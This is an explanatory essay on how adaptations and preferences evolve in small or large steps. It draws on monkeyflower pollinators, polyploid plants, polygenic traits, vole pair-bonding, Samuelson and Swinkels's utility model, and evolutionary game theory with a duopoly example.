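| Plant | Bumblebee visits per 1,000 flower-hours | Hummingbird visits per 1,000 flower-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *M. lewisii*, normal pink | 15.4 | 0.02 |
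| *M. lewisii*, changed to yellow-orange | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| *M. cardinalis*, normal red | 0.15 | 189 |
| *M. cardinalis*, changed to dark pink | 10.9 | 168 |

Changing the flower colour of *M. lewisii* multiplied hummingbird visits by 68, and changing the flower colour of *M. cardinalis* multiplied bumblebee visits by 74. These multiples are unreliable, because hummingbirds visited the normal pink *M. lewisii* only once and bumblebees visited the normal red *M. cardinalis* only twice. The direction of the change is much more certain, because the botanists saw more than 5,000 visits in all.

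The yellow-orange plants attracted new visitors but lost most of their old ones, and received only 26 per cent as many total visits as normal *M. lewisii*. The botanists estimated that bumblebees would have to become nine times rarer relative to hummingbirds before the two colours received equal numbers of visits, so the mutation could begin a switch to hummingbirds only after a large change in the local pollinators. For the dark pink *M. cardinalis*, whose total visits fell by 5 per cent, a doubling of bumblebees would be enough to make visits to the two colours equal.

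Liang, Chen and colleagues later identified the gene, *YUP*, in *Taxon-specific, phased siRNAs underlie a speciation locus in monkeyflowers*. It makes small RNA molecules that silence a master gene for yellow pigment. When they added the *M. lewisii* version to orange-flowered plants, the yellow pigment disappeared in all 30 plant lines they produced, so *YUP* can change the colour by itself. But two other flower-colour genes lie beside it, and the chromosomes of the two species rarely exchange pieces there, so the plants in the field experiment may have received more than one gene from the other species.

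A hummingbird flower also differs from a bee flower in shape, scent and nectar. In 2025, *Within-species floral evolution reveals convergence in adaptive walks during incipient pollinator shift* described yellow-flowered populations of two red monkeyflower species. Both populations had also evolved stronger scents and wider openings. Bumblebees with no experience of flowers preferred the yellow ones but had trouble handling them. This suggests that a colour change can attract a new pollinator before the rest of the flower suits it.

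Pollinators do not always keep plant species apart either. The wildflowers *Penstemon davidsonii* and *P. newberryi* hybridise where they meet. According to *Genomic signatures of reproductive isolation are decoupled from floral divergence* (2026), the reproductive barriers between them do not match the differences between their flowers. In models of animal vision, hummingbirds could distinguish the two species' flower colours, but honeybees probably could not.

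### New species and transformed organs in a single step

Chromosome doubling, which biologists call polyploidy, can reproductively isolate a line of plants within a generation. A plant normally has two sets of chromosomes and passes on one. A plant with four sets passes on two, so a cross with an ordinary neighbour gives offspring with three. Three sets cannot pair off evenly when the offspring make pollen and eggs, so most of them are sterile. In 2009 Troy Wood and colleagues estimated that about 15 per cent of speciation events in flowering plants, and 31 per cent in ferns, involved an increase in the number of chromosome sets.

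Three European species of goatsbeard, a relative of the dandelion, reached the north-western United States in the early twentieth century. They hybridised there, and the hybrids' chromosomes doubled, producing two new species that Marion Ownbey described in 1950.

A new polyploid plant has few compatible mates, the problem that Goldschmidt's critics raised about hopeful monsters. Most of the pollen that reaches it comes from plants with which it cannot have fertile offspring. Many plants avoid this problem by fertilising themselves or by spreading through roots and shoots, which few animals can do.

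Doubling combined with hybridisation can also disturb the genome more widely. *The effect of polyploidy and hybridization on the evolution of floral colour* lists rearranged chromosomes, mobile pieces of DNA and altered gene activity among the possible results. This combination is the nearest real process to Goldschmidt's systemic mutation. It fits his claim that a new species can arise in one step, but not his claim about new ways of life, because a new polyploid has the same organs as its parents.

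A homeotic mutant of shepherd's purse, a common weed, grows in fairly stable wild populations, unlike the flies with legs for antennae. Its flowers have extra stamens, the organs that make pollen, in place of petals. In 2009 Janine Ziermann and colleagues reported a three-year garden experiment in which insects visited normal flowers about twice as often as mutant ones, but both forms produced about the same number of seeds per fruit. Normal plants made more flowers and fruits, but the mutant's seeds germinated better, and the researchers concluded that the two forms had similar fitness.

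The mutant shows that a plant can survive the transformation of a whole set of organs, probably because shepherd's purse mostly fertilises itself and hardly needs petals. But since the mutant's fitness is similar to that of normal plants, selection would do little to spread the new form. The mutant fits Goldschmidt's description of a monster, but there is no evidence yet that it is a hopeful one, as it has not become a separate species or adopted a new way of life.

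### Traits that depend on many small variants

Human height is the best-studied example of a trait that, unlike stickleback armour, is influenced by many genetic variants of small effect. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height. Together the variants explained about 40 per cent of the variance among people of European ancestry, an average of roughly 0.003 per cent each. These figures describe differences among people alive today and do not show which variants selection favoured in the past.

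Experiments on fruit flies provide more direct evidence. In *Genetic redundancy fuels polygenic adaptation in Drosophila*, researchers kept ten copies of one population in a new temperature regime for 60 generations and found 99 variants that selection had favoured. The populations improved in similar ways, but each variant became more common in only some of them, so many different combinations of variants could evidently produce similar improvements. Kwakye and colleagues similarly found that the most common freshwater variants in sticklebacks differed between lakes.

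A population like this can change a great deal without any large mutation, because selection only has to make many existing variants slightly more common. The 99 variants are unlikely to be the full set, because their average advantage was about 6 per cent and variants with much smaller advantages would have been very hard to distinguish from chance.

### Why studies find too many large effects

Small studies miss most weak effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Suppose a gene region adds one plate to a fish, but a small cross measures this effect with a standard error of one plate. To avoid false alarms, the researchers report only estimates above two plates. They will detect the region in about 16 per cent of such crosses, and the average effect they report will be 2.5 plates. With 16 times as many fish, the standard error falls to a quarter of a plate and the threshold to half a plate.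 They will now detect the region about 98 per cent of the time, and the average effect they report will be almost exactly one plate.

Geneticists call this exaggeration the Beavis effect, after William Beavis, who demonstrated it in simulated crosses. In 2012 Matthew Rockman included it in a broad critique of the search for the exact DNA changes behind differences in traits. *Identifying the genes underlying quantitative traits* summarises his argument. The usual methods favour variants of large effect, so the known cases are a biased sample of all the variants that matter. Rockman argued that neither theory nor data show that large-effect variants are the main source of adaptation. He also thought that these variants often differ from small-effect ones at the molecular level. If so, lessons from the known genes would not apply to the rest.

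*Identifying the genes underlying quantitative traits* accepts much of this but defends the search for these genes, arguing that knowing them is useful whether their effects are large or small. Identifying them can show, for example, whether separate populations use the same genes, and whether they adapt through new mutations or old variants. This defence is reasonable, but it does not answer Rockman's point about how common large effects are.

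Detection bias cannot explain the best cases of large effect. Kingsley's group restored the missing pelvis by adding DNA, so they did not rely on a statistical threshold alone. Schluter and colleagues could compare their pond result with the spread of the same gene in an Alaskan lake. Adaptive changes of large effect therefore do exist. But researchers chose sticklebacks and monkeyflowers partly because their differences were so conspicuous, so results from these species cannot show how much of adaptation consists of such changes.

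The question was still open in August 2026, when *Genomic Signatures of Selection Are Enriched in Differentially Expressed Genes in Sticklebacks* contrasted the many small effects that theory predicts with the moderate and large ones that researchers often find in crosses. Linking a variant with a small effect to the trait it changes remains difficult, partly because its effect can depend on the environment and the animal's other genes.

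### How the supply of mutations steers evolution

Selection can only favour mutations that occur, and some occur far more often than others. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, considers a population that is waiting for one of two helpful mutations, A and B. The odds that A reaches fixation first are

(u<sub>A</sub> / u<sub>B</sub>) × (s<sub>A</sub> / s<sub>B</sub>)

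where u is the rate at which each mutation arises and s is its selective advantage. If A arises ten times as often as B but helps only half as much, the odds are five to one in favour of A. Doubling a mutation's rate therefore has the same effect on the odds as doubling its advantage.

The formula holds only when helpful mutations are so rare that the population has to wait for them. In Stoltzfus's simulations, mutation bias had essentially no effect if both variants were already present, even at a frequency of 0.5 per cent. Selection then acted on both at once, and the fitter one nearly always won.

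Stoltzfus cites an experiment in which a virus adapted in the presence of a chemical that causes mainly one type of DNA change. Mutations that cut a protein short evolved 11 times, and all 11 came from that type of change. The loss of the pelvis in sticklebacks may be a natural example. The DNA around the *Pitx1* switch breaks unusually easily, which makes deletions more common. *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution* describes modelling in which ordinary mutation rates were very unlikely to produce the repeated losses. It also questions how general this is, since sticklebacks often adapt through variants that are already present.

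The same reasoning applies to tastes. If two changes in an animal's tastes would help it equally, the one that mutations produce more often is likely to evolve first. For example, if mutations often strengthen the taste for sweet food but rarely alter the taste for a particular mineral, the first taste may improve long before the second, even if the second matters more.

### Genes that affect preferences

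Willingness to take risks is one of the few human preferences that geneticists have studied in very large samples. In 2019 Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues published a genome-wide study of more than 900,000 people who had described their own attitude to risk in surveys. They found 124 variants associated with risk tolerance, in 99 regions of the genome. No variant explained more than about 0.02 per cent of the variance in risk tolerance. If a variant's two versions are equally common, each copy shifts a person's risk tolerance by at most about 2 per cent of a standard deviation. A score that combined variants from across the genome explained up to about 1.6 per cent of the variance in new samples.

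Earlier, much smaller studies had linked risk-taking to a few well-known genes, such as those involved in dopamine and serotonin signalling. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues found no evidence that these genes mattered more than others, as expected given the bias of small studies.

These results show that many small variants contribute to differences in risk tolerance among people today, but not that risk tolerance evolved in small steps. If a mutation of large effect reached fixation long ago, everyone now carries it, so a study of differences among people cannot detect it. Survey answers also measure valuations imperfectly, because they reflect people's beliefs and circumstances as well as their tastes.

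Crosses between species can reveal genetic differences that have become fixed. The tropical butterflies *Heliconius melpomene* and *H. cydno* have different wing patterns, and males mostly court females with their own species' pattern. In 2019 Richard Merrill and colleagues crossed the two species and found three gene regions that together explained about 60 per cent of the difference in male preference. This is strong evidence that a few regions can have large effects on mate preference, although each region may contain several mutations.

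The best-known experiments on genes and preferences used voles. Prairie voles form lasting pair bonds, while meadow voles usually do not. Researchers test for a bond by letting a vole move between its partner and a stranger and measuring how long it huddles with each. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add copies of one gene to a reward area in the brains of male meadow voles. The gene makes a receptor for vasopressin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. The treated males then preferred their partners, much as prairie voles do.

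The experiment showed that this one gene could strengthen a preference for a partner, but not that pair bonding had evolved through a change in it. Researchers suspected a stretch of repetitive DNA beside the gene, but in 2006 Sabine Fink and colleagues looked for this DNA in many other rodents and found it in numerous species that do not form pair bonds.

Many researchers thought a second receptor, the one for oxytocin, was essential for pair bonding, because drugs that block it had prevented prairie voles from forming partner preferences. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to disable the receptor's gene in prairie voles, and the animals still formed partner preferences, gave birth and raised young. Other systems may have compensated during development, or the drugs may have affected more than the receptor. In 2025 Annaliese Beery's laboratory reported that voles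 without the receptor were slower to form preferences for familiar companions of the same sex, so the receptor seems to affect how readily some attachments form.

The vole studies make it more plausible that mutations can adjust a valuation. A meadow vole already has a reward system and can already recognise other voles, and adding one gene was enough to make it favour a particular companion. This resembles Dawkins's lengthened airliner. But researchers used a virus to deliver extra genes to one part of the brain, which differs from a natural mutation, and they measured hours of huddling rather than fitness.

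To show how a preference evolved, researchers would have to find the mutations behind it, work out the order in which they spread, and measure how each one affected reproductive success. The stickleback studies have done part of this for armour, but the studies of risk tolerance, butterflies and voles have not done it for any preference.

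## How a slightly stronger liking can raise fitness

Mutations can probably strengthen or weaken a preference, as the vole experiments suggest, but a stronger preference does not always help an animal. It helps if the animal would otherwise turn down too many good opportunities. Samuelson and Swinkels built a small mathematical model of such mistakes. Their remark about steak and hopeful monsters is a footnote to the model's main result.

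### A choice between accepting and refusing

The agent in the model decides once in its life whether to accept or refuse an option, such as food that lies close to a rival. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, so the agent's average chance of success is its fitness. Both probabilities vary between situations. For example, refusing food is more dangerous in a drought. If p and q never varied, a strong liking for the better choice would be enough to maximize fitness.

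The agent does not know p or q. It receives a noisy signal of each and turns both signals into estimates with the same fixed rule, which Samuelson and Swinkels call φ. A higher signal always gives a higher estimate, but the rule does not adjust for one signal being less reliable than the other. An animal might have good evidence about the dangers of a hunt and poor evidence about the dangers of going hungry, and it would still trust both equally. The argument depends on this restriction, because an agent that could weigh each signal correctly would need no utility for anything except success.

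Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. Accepting the option adds a utility y, whatever happens afterwards, and this y is a valuation in the sense used so far. If the option is a steak, y is the pleasure of eating it, as distinct from the benefit of surviving. A negative y is a distaste. The utility of success can be set at 1 because only the size of y relative to it affects the agent's choices.

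Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of accepting, and let δ be the agent's estimate of it. Ideally, the agent would accept whenever Δ is positive. In fact it accepts whenever

y + δ > 0

An agent with y = 0.2 therefore accepts even when it believes that accepting lowers its chance of success, as long as it estimates the drop to be less than 0.2.

### Which way selection pushes the liking

Suppose a mutation raises y slightly. Most of the agent's decisions stay the same, because it was already clearly for or against the option. The only decisions that change are those in which δ was just below −y, so that the agent narrowly refused and now narrowly accepts. Whether the mutation helps depends on the average true advantage of accepting in those situations, which is

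E{Δ | δ = −y}

The expression is the expected value of Δ when the agent's estimate is −y. If it is positive, accepting is on average better when the agent is indifferent, so a slightly higher y raises fitness. If it is negative, a slightly lower y raises fitness. The slope of the fitness landscape is this expected value multiplied by how often the agent's estimate falls near −y. If neither is zero, a small change in y has a first-order effect on fitness.

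Fitness is highest where

E{Δ | δ = −y} = 0

At this value of y, the agent is indifferent exactly when a perfect reasoner who knew only the agent's estimate would be. If the agent already reads its signals correctly, the best y is zero. Noise in the signals will still cause mistakes, but no liking or distaste could reduce them.

Errors the agent makes when it is far from indifferent do not affect the best y. An animal that overrates a feast would have accepted it anyway. Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate this with an agent for which the true advantage of an option averages a + bδ, where δ is the agent's estimate. Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and the agent's typical estimate is 0.4. The true advantage is then typically 0.3, so the agent is too optimistic on average. But when it estimates the advantage at −0.1, the true advantage averages +0.05, and it refuses an option it should have accepted.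 The true advantage reaches zero only at an estimate of −0.2, so the best y is 0.2. Selection therefore makes this agent like the option more, even though it already overrates the option on average.

The best y in this example is a/b, so it grows as b shrinks. A small b means that the agent's estimate carries little information about the truth. With b = 0.2, the best y is 0.5, and as b approaches zero the urge to accept becomes almost irresistible. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can choose not to blink, but only for a few seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

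An agent whose estimates are right on average for both choices can still benefit from a distaste. In another of their examples, accepting and refusing each succeed a quarter of the time, but such an agent's estimate for refusing never exceeds one half, so it is undecided only about options with p below one half. In those undecided cases p averages about 0.18, which is worse than refusing, so selection favours a negative y.

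This may explain why people fear some dangers more than others that kill as often. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and is otherwise harmless, and a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. One meal is more dangerous than one crossing, but someone who eats the mushroom usually falls ill and learns to avoid it, while someone who crosses the swamp safely learns almost nothing. After 1,000 crossings, the chance of having died is about 63 per cent. An inborn fear of the snakes is therefore more useful than one of the mushrooms, because people can learn from experience to avoid the mushrooms.

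### A worked example

In the clearest example of how the liking evolves, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. Refusing has a fixed one-in-three chance of success, but the agent does not know this. Its signal about refusing is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value.

With y = 0, the agent is indifferent when p equals the noise. In these cases p is spread evenly over all its values and averages 1/2, while refusing is worth 1/3. Accepting is therefore better by 1/6 on average, so a slightly stronger liking raises fitness. In general, E{Δ | δ = t} = 1/6 + t/2. Substituting t = −y and setting the expectation to zero gives the best value, y = 1/3.

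Samuelson and Swinkels do not give the agent's overall chance of success, but it follows from their assumptions. An agent that always accepted would succeed half the time. For y between 0 and 1, the agent refuses an option of quality p with probability 1 − p − y, or never if p + y is above 1, and each refusal costs it p − 1/3. Averaging these costs over all values of p and subtracting them from one half gives a chance of success of

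1/2 + y(1 − y)²/6

The table shows what happens as the liking grows. The error rates are shares of all situations. The row for −0.1 was calculated separately because the formula does not cover negative values.

| Liking for the option, y | Good options refused | Bad options accepted | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 29% | 3% | 0.482 |
| 0 | 22% | 6% | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 9% | 0.5135 |
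| 1/3 | 6% | 17% | 0.5247 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 31% | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 0.500 |

The first step, from 0 to 0.1, changes about one decision in ten and raises the chance of success by 0.0135, a relative gain of 2.7 per cent. The next two steps of the same size add 0.0078 and 0.0032. A fourth would overshoot the optimum and reduce the chance by 0.0005. At the best value of y, the agent accepts bad options more often than it refuses good ones. This is worthwhile because accepting a bad option lowers its chance of success by at most a third, while refusing a good one can lower it by up to two thirds.

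Large mutations can also help in this example. A single mutation from zero to anywhere between 0.1 and about 0.65 would raise fitness more than a mutation to 0.1. A mutation to 0.8 would still raise fitness, but less than half as much as a mutation to 0.1. An agent with y = 1 accepts everything and does no better than an agent with no liking at all.

### Why no hopeful monster is necessary

In the footnote about steak, Samuelson and Swinkels start from the idea that evolution need only find solutions that are hard to improve on, not perfect ones. They therefore consider whether mutations could easily make the adjustments the model calls for. They think mutations could, because an agent gains from a small push towards accepting, such as a slightly stronger liking for steak, whenever E{Δ | δ = −y} is positive.

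Samuelson and Swinkels claim in the footnote only that small steps are enough. They make no assumptions about how mutations arise, although they expect most to be small variations on existing utilities. Their model also allows a large mutation to reach the same peak faster.

Small steps will reach the best y only if no lower peak is in the way. To ensure this, Samuelson and Swinkels assume that E{Δ | δ = t} never falls as t rises (their condition (3)). This means that an option that looks better to the agent is on average at least as good as one that looks worse. Under this condition, E{Δ | δ = −y} can only fall or stay level as y rises. Fitness rises with y while this expectation is positive and falls once it is negative, so the fitness landscape has a single peak.

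The condition does not follow from the rest of the model, obvious as it may seem. Each signal may be informative by itself, so that a higher signal about accepting means a higher p. But the agent's estimate δ is the difference between two readings, and many combinations of signals can produce the same difference. An option that looks much worse than refusing may therefore be no worse than one that looks only slightly worse. When the condition fails, the landscape can have several peaks. Even when it holds, parts of the landscape may be flat. In the worked example, a population with y above 1 accepts everything, and a slightly weaker liking would change none of its decisions.

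### Why a better rule does not help at first

In this model, a small liking changes some of the agent's decisions immediately. Mutations that change how the agent reads its signals have no effect at the start, even if its problem is bad information. When y is zero, the agent accepts whenever the signal for accepting is higher than the signal for refusing. Such mutations alter φ, which changes both estimates but not which is higher, so the agent's decisions stay the same.

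To use its information better, the agent would need a separate rule for the second signal. Under the ideal rule in the worked example, the agent would ignore the noise and always put the chance of success after refusing at one third. It would then succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. With the best liking, it succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time, which recovers four ninths of the loss but leaves the false belief in place. A separate rule could also improve by small steps, since discounting the noise a little would help. But an animal would need such a rule for every kind of situation it might meet, whereas one liking for steak applies wherever there is steak.

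Samuelson and Swinkels compare what people know about grammar with what they would need to know about nutrition. People seem to be born with a basic knowledge of grammar, which a couple of dozen pages could describe fairly completely. A summary of today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still be a worse guide than taste. More brainpower also has drawbacks, because human brains use a lot of energy, infants' large heads endanger mothers in childbirth, and children take many years to mature.

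A single liking can be too crude when an animal's errors differ between situations. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt but poor information about whether it can afford to leave a steak uneaten. A liking strong enough to make it eat the steak in front of it would also send it on foolish hunts. Samuelson and Swinkels propose a second valuation, a displeasure the agent feels only when it passes up food that is present. In one of their examples, the agent should have a push of 1/8 towards food it must go out to get, but 3/8 towards food within reach. A liking of 1/8 and a displeasure of 1/4 at leaving the food uneaten produce both. This displeasure is the main subject of their paper because it explains temptation, as when a dieter may be happier never to have seen the steak. Mutations could also raise or lower it a little at a time.

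### Other explanations of why animals like food

The economist Arthur Robson had already offered a different explanation for likings in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). He considered an individual that repeatedly chooses between sources of food without knowing how much each will yield. He showed that a simple rule of thumb leads to the best choices if the individual's utility function reflects the rate at which food produces offspring. The individual needs no beliefs about probabilities.

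Robson (2001) argued in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an animal would have too few offspring to learn which option produces more of them by trying each one. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a worked example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An animal tries each option once, then settles on the one that did better, or picks at random if they tie. It ends up with the worse option a third of the time. To reduce that to 1 in 100, it would need to try each option roughly 20 times. An animal born with a preference for A avoids this mistake because its preference reflects the experience of many ancestors.

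Robson and Robalino compare the experimenting animal only with one that always chooses A, but a much weaker preference would bring most of the benefit. Suppose the animal still relies on its trials but has a slight liking for A that decides ties. The trials tie in 4 cases out of 9, so the liking raises its chance of choosing A from 6/9 to 8/9, which is two thirds of the gain from always choosing A. As in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the liking helps because it acts when the animal is undecided.

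Samuelson and Swinkels's agent misreads the evidence it has, whereas the individual in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) reasons perfectly but lacks some information. Natural selection has had time to build lasting facts, such as the value of fatty food, into inherited tastes. The individual can observe local facts, such as where the prey is today. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, a utility function equal to fitness plus an extra term for the action itself leads to the best choice given both kinds of information.

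In their simplest example, the individual chooses an amount x, such as how much to eat. Its own evidence points to one amount, and ancestral experience points to another, s. Its fitness falls with the square of the distance between x and the unknown best amount. The ideal utility function is then

fitness − k(x − s)²

where k is the precision of the ancestral information divided by the precision of the individual's own. If the two are equally precise, k is 1 and the individual chooses the midpoint between the two amounts. If the ancestral information is nine times as precise, k is 9 and the individual stays close to s. They offer polar bears and rivers as an illustration. A hiker on Baffin Island worries more about bears, although the many river crossings are more dangerous in total. There is rarely a good reason to approach a bear, but there are often good reasons to cross a river, so it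 makes sense for people to have a strong inborn fear of bears and to judge rivers for themselves.

Rayo and Robson do not model how the extra term evolves, but in this example small steps would work. When the two kinds of information are equally precise, raising k from 0 to 0.1 reduces the average squared error by about 17 per cent, and raising it to 1 halves the error. This assumes that the pull is already towards the right amount, which would also have to evolve. Their result leaves no mistakes that a better utility function could prevent, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels expect lasting biases, because the two papers make different assumptions about reasoning. An animal that combines its evidence badly will not make the best choices just because its tastes contain ancestral information.

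### Likings that adjust within a lifetime

In all these models, an inherited liking stays the same throughout an animal's life. But the responses of neurons to rewards can rescale with experience. Robson reports an experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz (1999), who offered monkeys pairs of rewards while recording from neurons behind the forehead. Many neurons responded strongly to the better reward in each pair, so the same reward could produce a strong response in one pairing and a weak one in another.

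Robson compares such a system to a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only if the user has set it to the right range. Suppose an animal can only tell whether an option is above or below some threshold. If both options are on the same side, it has to guess and is wrong half the time. The best threshold is the median of the options it usually meets, and with that threshold it picks the worse option a quarter of the time. With nine thresholds, the best arrangement divides the options into ten equally common groups, and the error rate falls to 5 per cent. If the food supply changes, the thresholds should move too.

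*Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) gives a simple rule for moving the thresholds. Each time an outcome falls between two thresholds, both move a small step closer together. Thresholds gradually gather in the range where outcomes are common, and if the steps are small enough, they settle very near the best positions. Robson and Robalino simulated nine thresholds over 100,000 periods and made the rewards permanently better after the first 20,000. Average utility jumped and then sank back to its old level, much as people are said to get used to good fortune.

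This is also adaptation by small steps, but the steps come from experience rather than mutation. Robson and colleagues treat the adjustment rule as a product of natural selection but do not model how it evolved. If they are right about utility, mutations may change the speed or range of the adjustment as well as the strength of particular likings.

Adjustment could also undo the benefit of a slightly stronger liking. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, y corrects an error that recurs in every generation. If an animal's pleasure in steak fades as it gets used to steak, but it still misjudges the risks as much as before, the correction fades too. Some feelings seem to resist adjustment. In *On the causes and consequences of hedonic adaptation*, Perez-Truglia (2012) argues that sensations that warn or defend, such as pain, do not adapt, and that theories like Robson's cannot explain why some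 feelings adapt and others don't.

### What the argument takes for granted

Samuelson and Swinkels find the value of y with the highest fitness and assume that selection will lead there. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, simulated the process. Their simulated animals lived on a grid, chose between two actions, and passed on their liking for one of the actions with random changes. When the animals initially underrated that action and could not improve their predictions, their average liking for it evolved to 0.88. When neither likings nor predictions could change, the average was 0.23.

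Korb and Brumley accept that likings compensate for poor predictions. They object to the claim, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels and to Rayo and Robson, that how much an animal likes an action is unrelated to how much the action helps it. In their simulations, the correlation between liking and fitness was positive when animals underrated the action, negative when they overrated it, and close to zero when they predicted accurately. The positive and negative correlations were only about 0.012 in size. More importantly, Samuelson and Swinkels do not claim that liking and benefit are unrelated. They write that a choice with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, so our powerful urges to flee dangerous animals and eat certain foods are no surprise. They do deny that utility measures the average value of an action.

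The simulation is also a poor test of small steps. Each animal has one fixed prediction for each action, so it makes the same choice every time. A slightly stronger liking has no effect until it is strong enough to change that choice, and then it changes every decision at once. Any further increase makes no difference to fitness, which probably explains why animals with accurate predictions, which needed no liking at all, still evolved an average liking of 0.74. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, animals face many different situations, always including some in which they are nearly indifferent. Fitness can rise smoothly with y only because of this variety.

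Mutations that change y slightly must also exist. This is plausible for people, whose risk tolerance has many small genetic influences, but no one has shown it for a taste like the one in the model. The changes must not be too small. In the worked example, a mutation that raised y from 0 to 0.001 would improve fitness by only about 0.03 per cent, an advantage that chance could easily outweigh in a population of around 1,500 breeding animals. This figure assumes one decision per lifetime, and the advantage would be about ten times as large if survival required success in ten such decisions in a row.

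Finally, an agent's success in the model does not depend on what other agents like or do. This is reasonable for a taste for carrots, but less so for food near a rival. If the rival can see how badly the agent wants the food, it may fight harder or give way sooner, and a stronger liking then changes p as well as the agent's decision.

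## Why small biases in preferences can pay in games

A liking for meat that would be too strong for an animal feeding alone can be an advantage when rivals are watching, because some of them may leave without a fight.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

In standard evolutionary game theory, each individual plays a fixed strategy, and selection acts on the strategies. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari started from preferences instead, in what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents inherit preferences and choose whatever best satisfies them, given what they expect others to do. Their combined choices determine each agent's material payoff, such as food or money. Selection depends only on this payoff, not on how much an agent enjoys the outcome, so an agent that enjoys revenge benefits only if others know it is vengeful and treat it better as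 a result.

*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) traces this literature to Güth and Yaari and to Robert Frank, who argued in the 1980s that emotions can work as commitments. Someone known for a bad temper is risky to cheat, even though losing their temper usually harms them. In 1960, Thomas Schelling had made a similar point about commitments in general.

Most of these models predict what agents will do using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent would prefer to change its own choice while the others keep theirs. The agents' preferences, which may be biased, determine which combinations are equilibria, but selection acts on the material payoffs that result.

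### A small bias in a market with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. If they make q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, the price is 1 − q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>, and production costs nothing. Profit plays the part of fitness. Firm 2 maximises its profit, but firm 1 maximises

profit + τq<sub>1</sub>

where τ is a valuation of output. The manager of firm 1 likes selling a lot, apart from the money it brings in.

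When τ is zero, each firm makes 1/3 and earns 1/9, or 0.1111. Now suppose τ is positive and firm 2 knows it. Firm 1's best quantity is (1 + τ − q<sub>2</sub>)/2 and firm 2's is (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/2. Solving the two equations gives

q<sub>1</sub> = (1 + 2τ)/3 and q<sub>2</sub> = (1 − τ)/3

Firm 2 makes less because it expects firm 1 to flood the market, and a lower price makes each extra unit less worthwhile. The price falls only to (1 − τ)/3, and firm 1's profit is

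(1 + τ − 2τ²)/9

If firm 2 cannot see the bias, it continues to make 1/3. Firm 1 then makes 1/3 + τ/2 and earns 1/9 − τ²/4.

| Bias τ | Firm 1's profit if firm 2 sees the bias | Firm 1's profit if the bias is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |
| 0.05 | 0.1161 | 0.1105 |
| 0.10 | 0.1200 | 0.1086 |
| 0.25 | 0.1250 | 0.0955 |
| 0.50 | 0.1111 | 0.0486 |

The hidden column shows how much profit firm 1 loses through its own bad choices when it is biased. An unbiased firm is already at the top of its profit curve, where the curve is nearly flat, so a small bias causes only a second-order loss, proportional to the square of the bias. Firm 2's retreat gives firm 1 a first-order gain, proportional to the bias itself. Even if the gain per unit of bias is small, it exceeds the loss when the bias is small enough.

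Small mutations have the same advantage in Fisher's geometric model. But an unbiased firm is already making the best choice it can given its rival's choice, so the whole first-order gain from a small bias comes from the change in its rival's choice.

Firm 1's best bias toward output against an unbiased rival is 1/4. It then earns 1/2, the same as if it could commit to a quantity before firm 2 chose, so a visible bias gives it the advantage of moving first. A bias above 1/2 leaves it worse off than no bias.

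### How general the result is

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that the duopoly is typical in this respect. They add a smooth distortion to an agent's true payoff. A single number, τ, sets the strength of the distortion, and an agent with τ = 0 cares only about its true payoff. The distortion could be altruism, concern for status, overconfidence or almost anything else. A negative τ reverses it, so that altruism, for example, becomes spite.

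They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of the distortion gives an agent a higher material payoff against an unbiased opponent than an unbiased agent would get. As a result, if types with higher payoffs grow faster, the population will not converge to one where everybody is unbiased.

The proof asks how fast agent 1's payoff π<sub>1</sub> changes as its bias rises from zero. If x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are the two agents' actions, the rate of change is

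(∂π<sub>1</sub>/∂x<sub>1</sub>)(dx<sub>1</sub>/dτ) + (∂π<sub>1</sub>/∂x<sub>2</sub>)(dx<sub>2</sub>/dτ)

The first term, the effect of agent 1's own change in behaviour, is zero because an unbiased agent is already choosing its best action. The second term is the effect of the opponent's response. In the duopoly, each unit of extra output by firm 2 costs firm 1 a third of a unit of profit, and firm 2 cuts its output by a third of a unit for each unit of bias, so the second term is (−1/3) × (−1/3) = 1/9. Heifetz and colleagues show that the second term is zero only in exceptional cases, such as games in which neither agent's action affects the other's payoff. Otherwise, a small bias helps if it has the same sign as the second term.

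"Almost every" is a mathematical statement about the set of all possible games, not about the size of the gain. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002), the working-paper version, includes a market like the one above in which a number b measures how strongly one firm's output lowers the other's price. Profit initially rises by 0.111 for each unit of bias when b is 1, compared with about 0.0012 when b is 0.1. The theorem covers both cases, but selection for the bias would be about 90 times weaker in the second.

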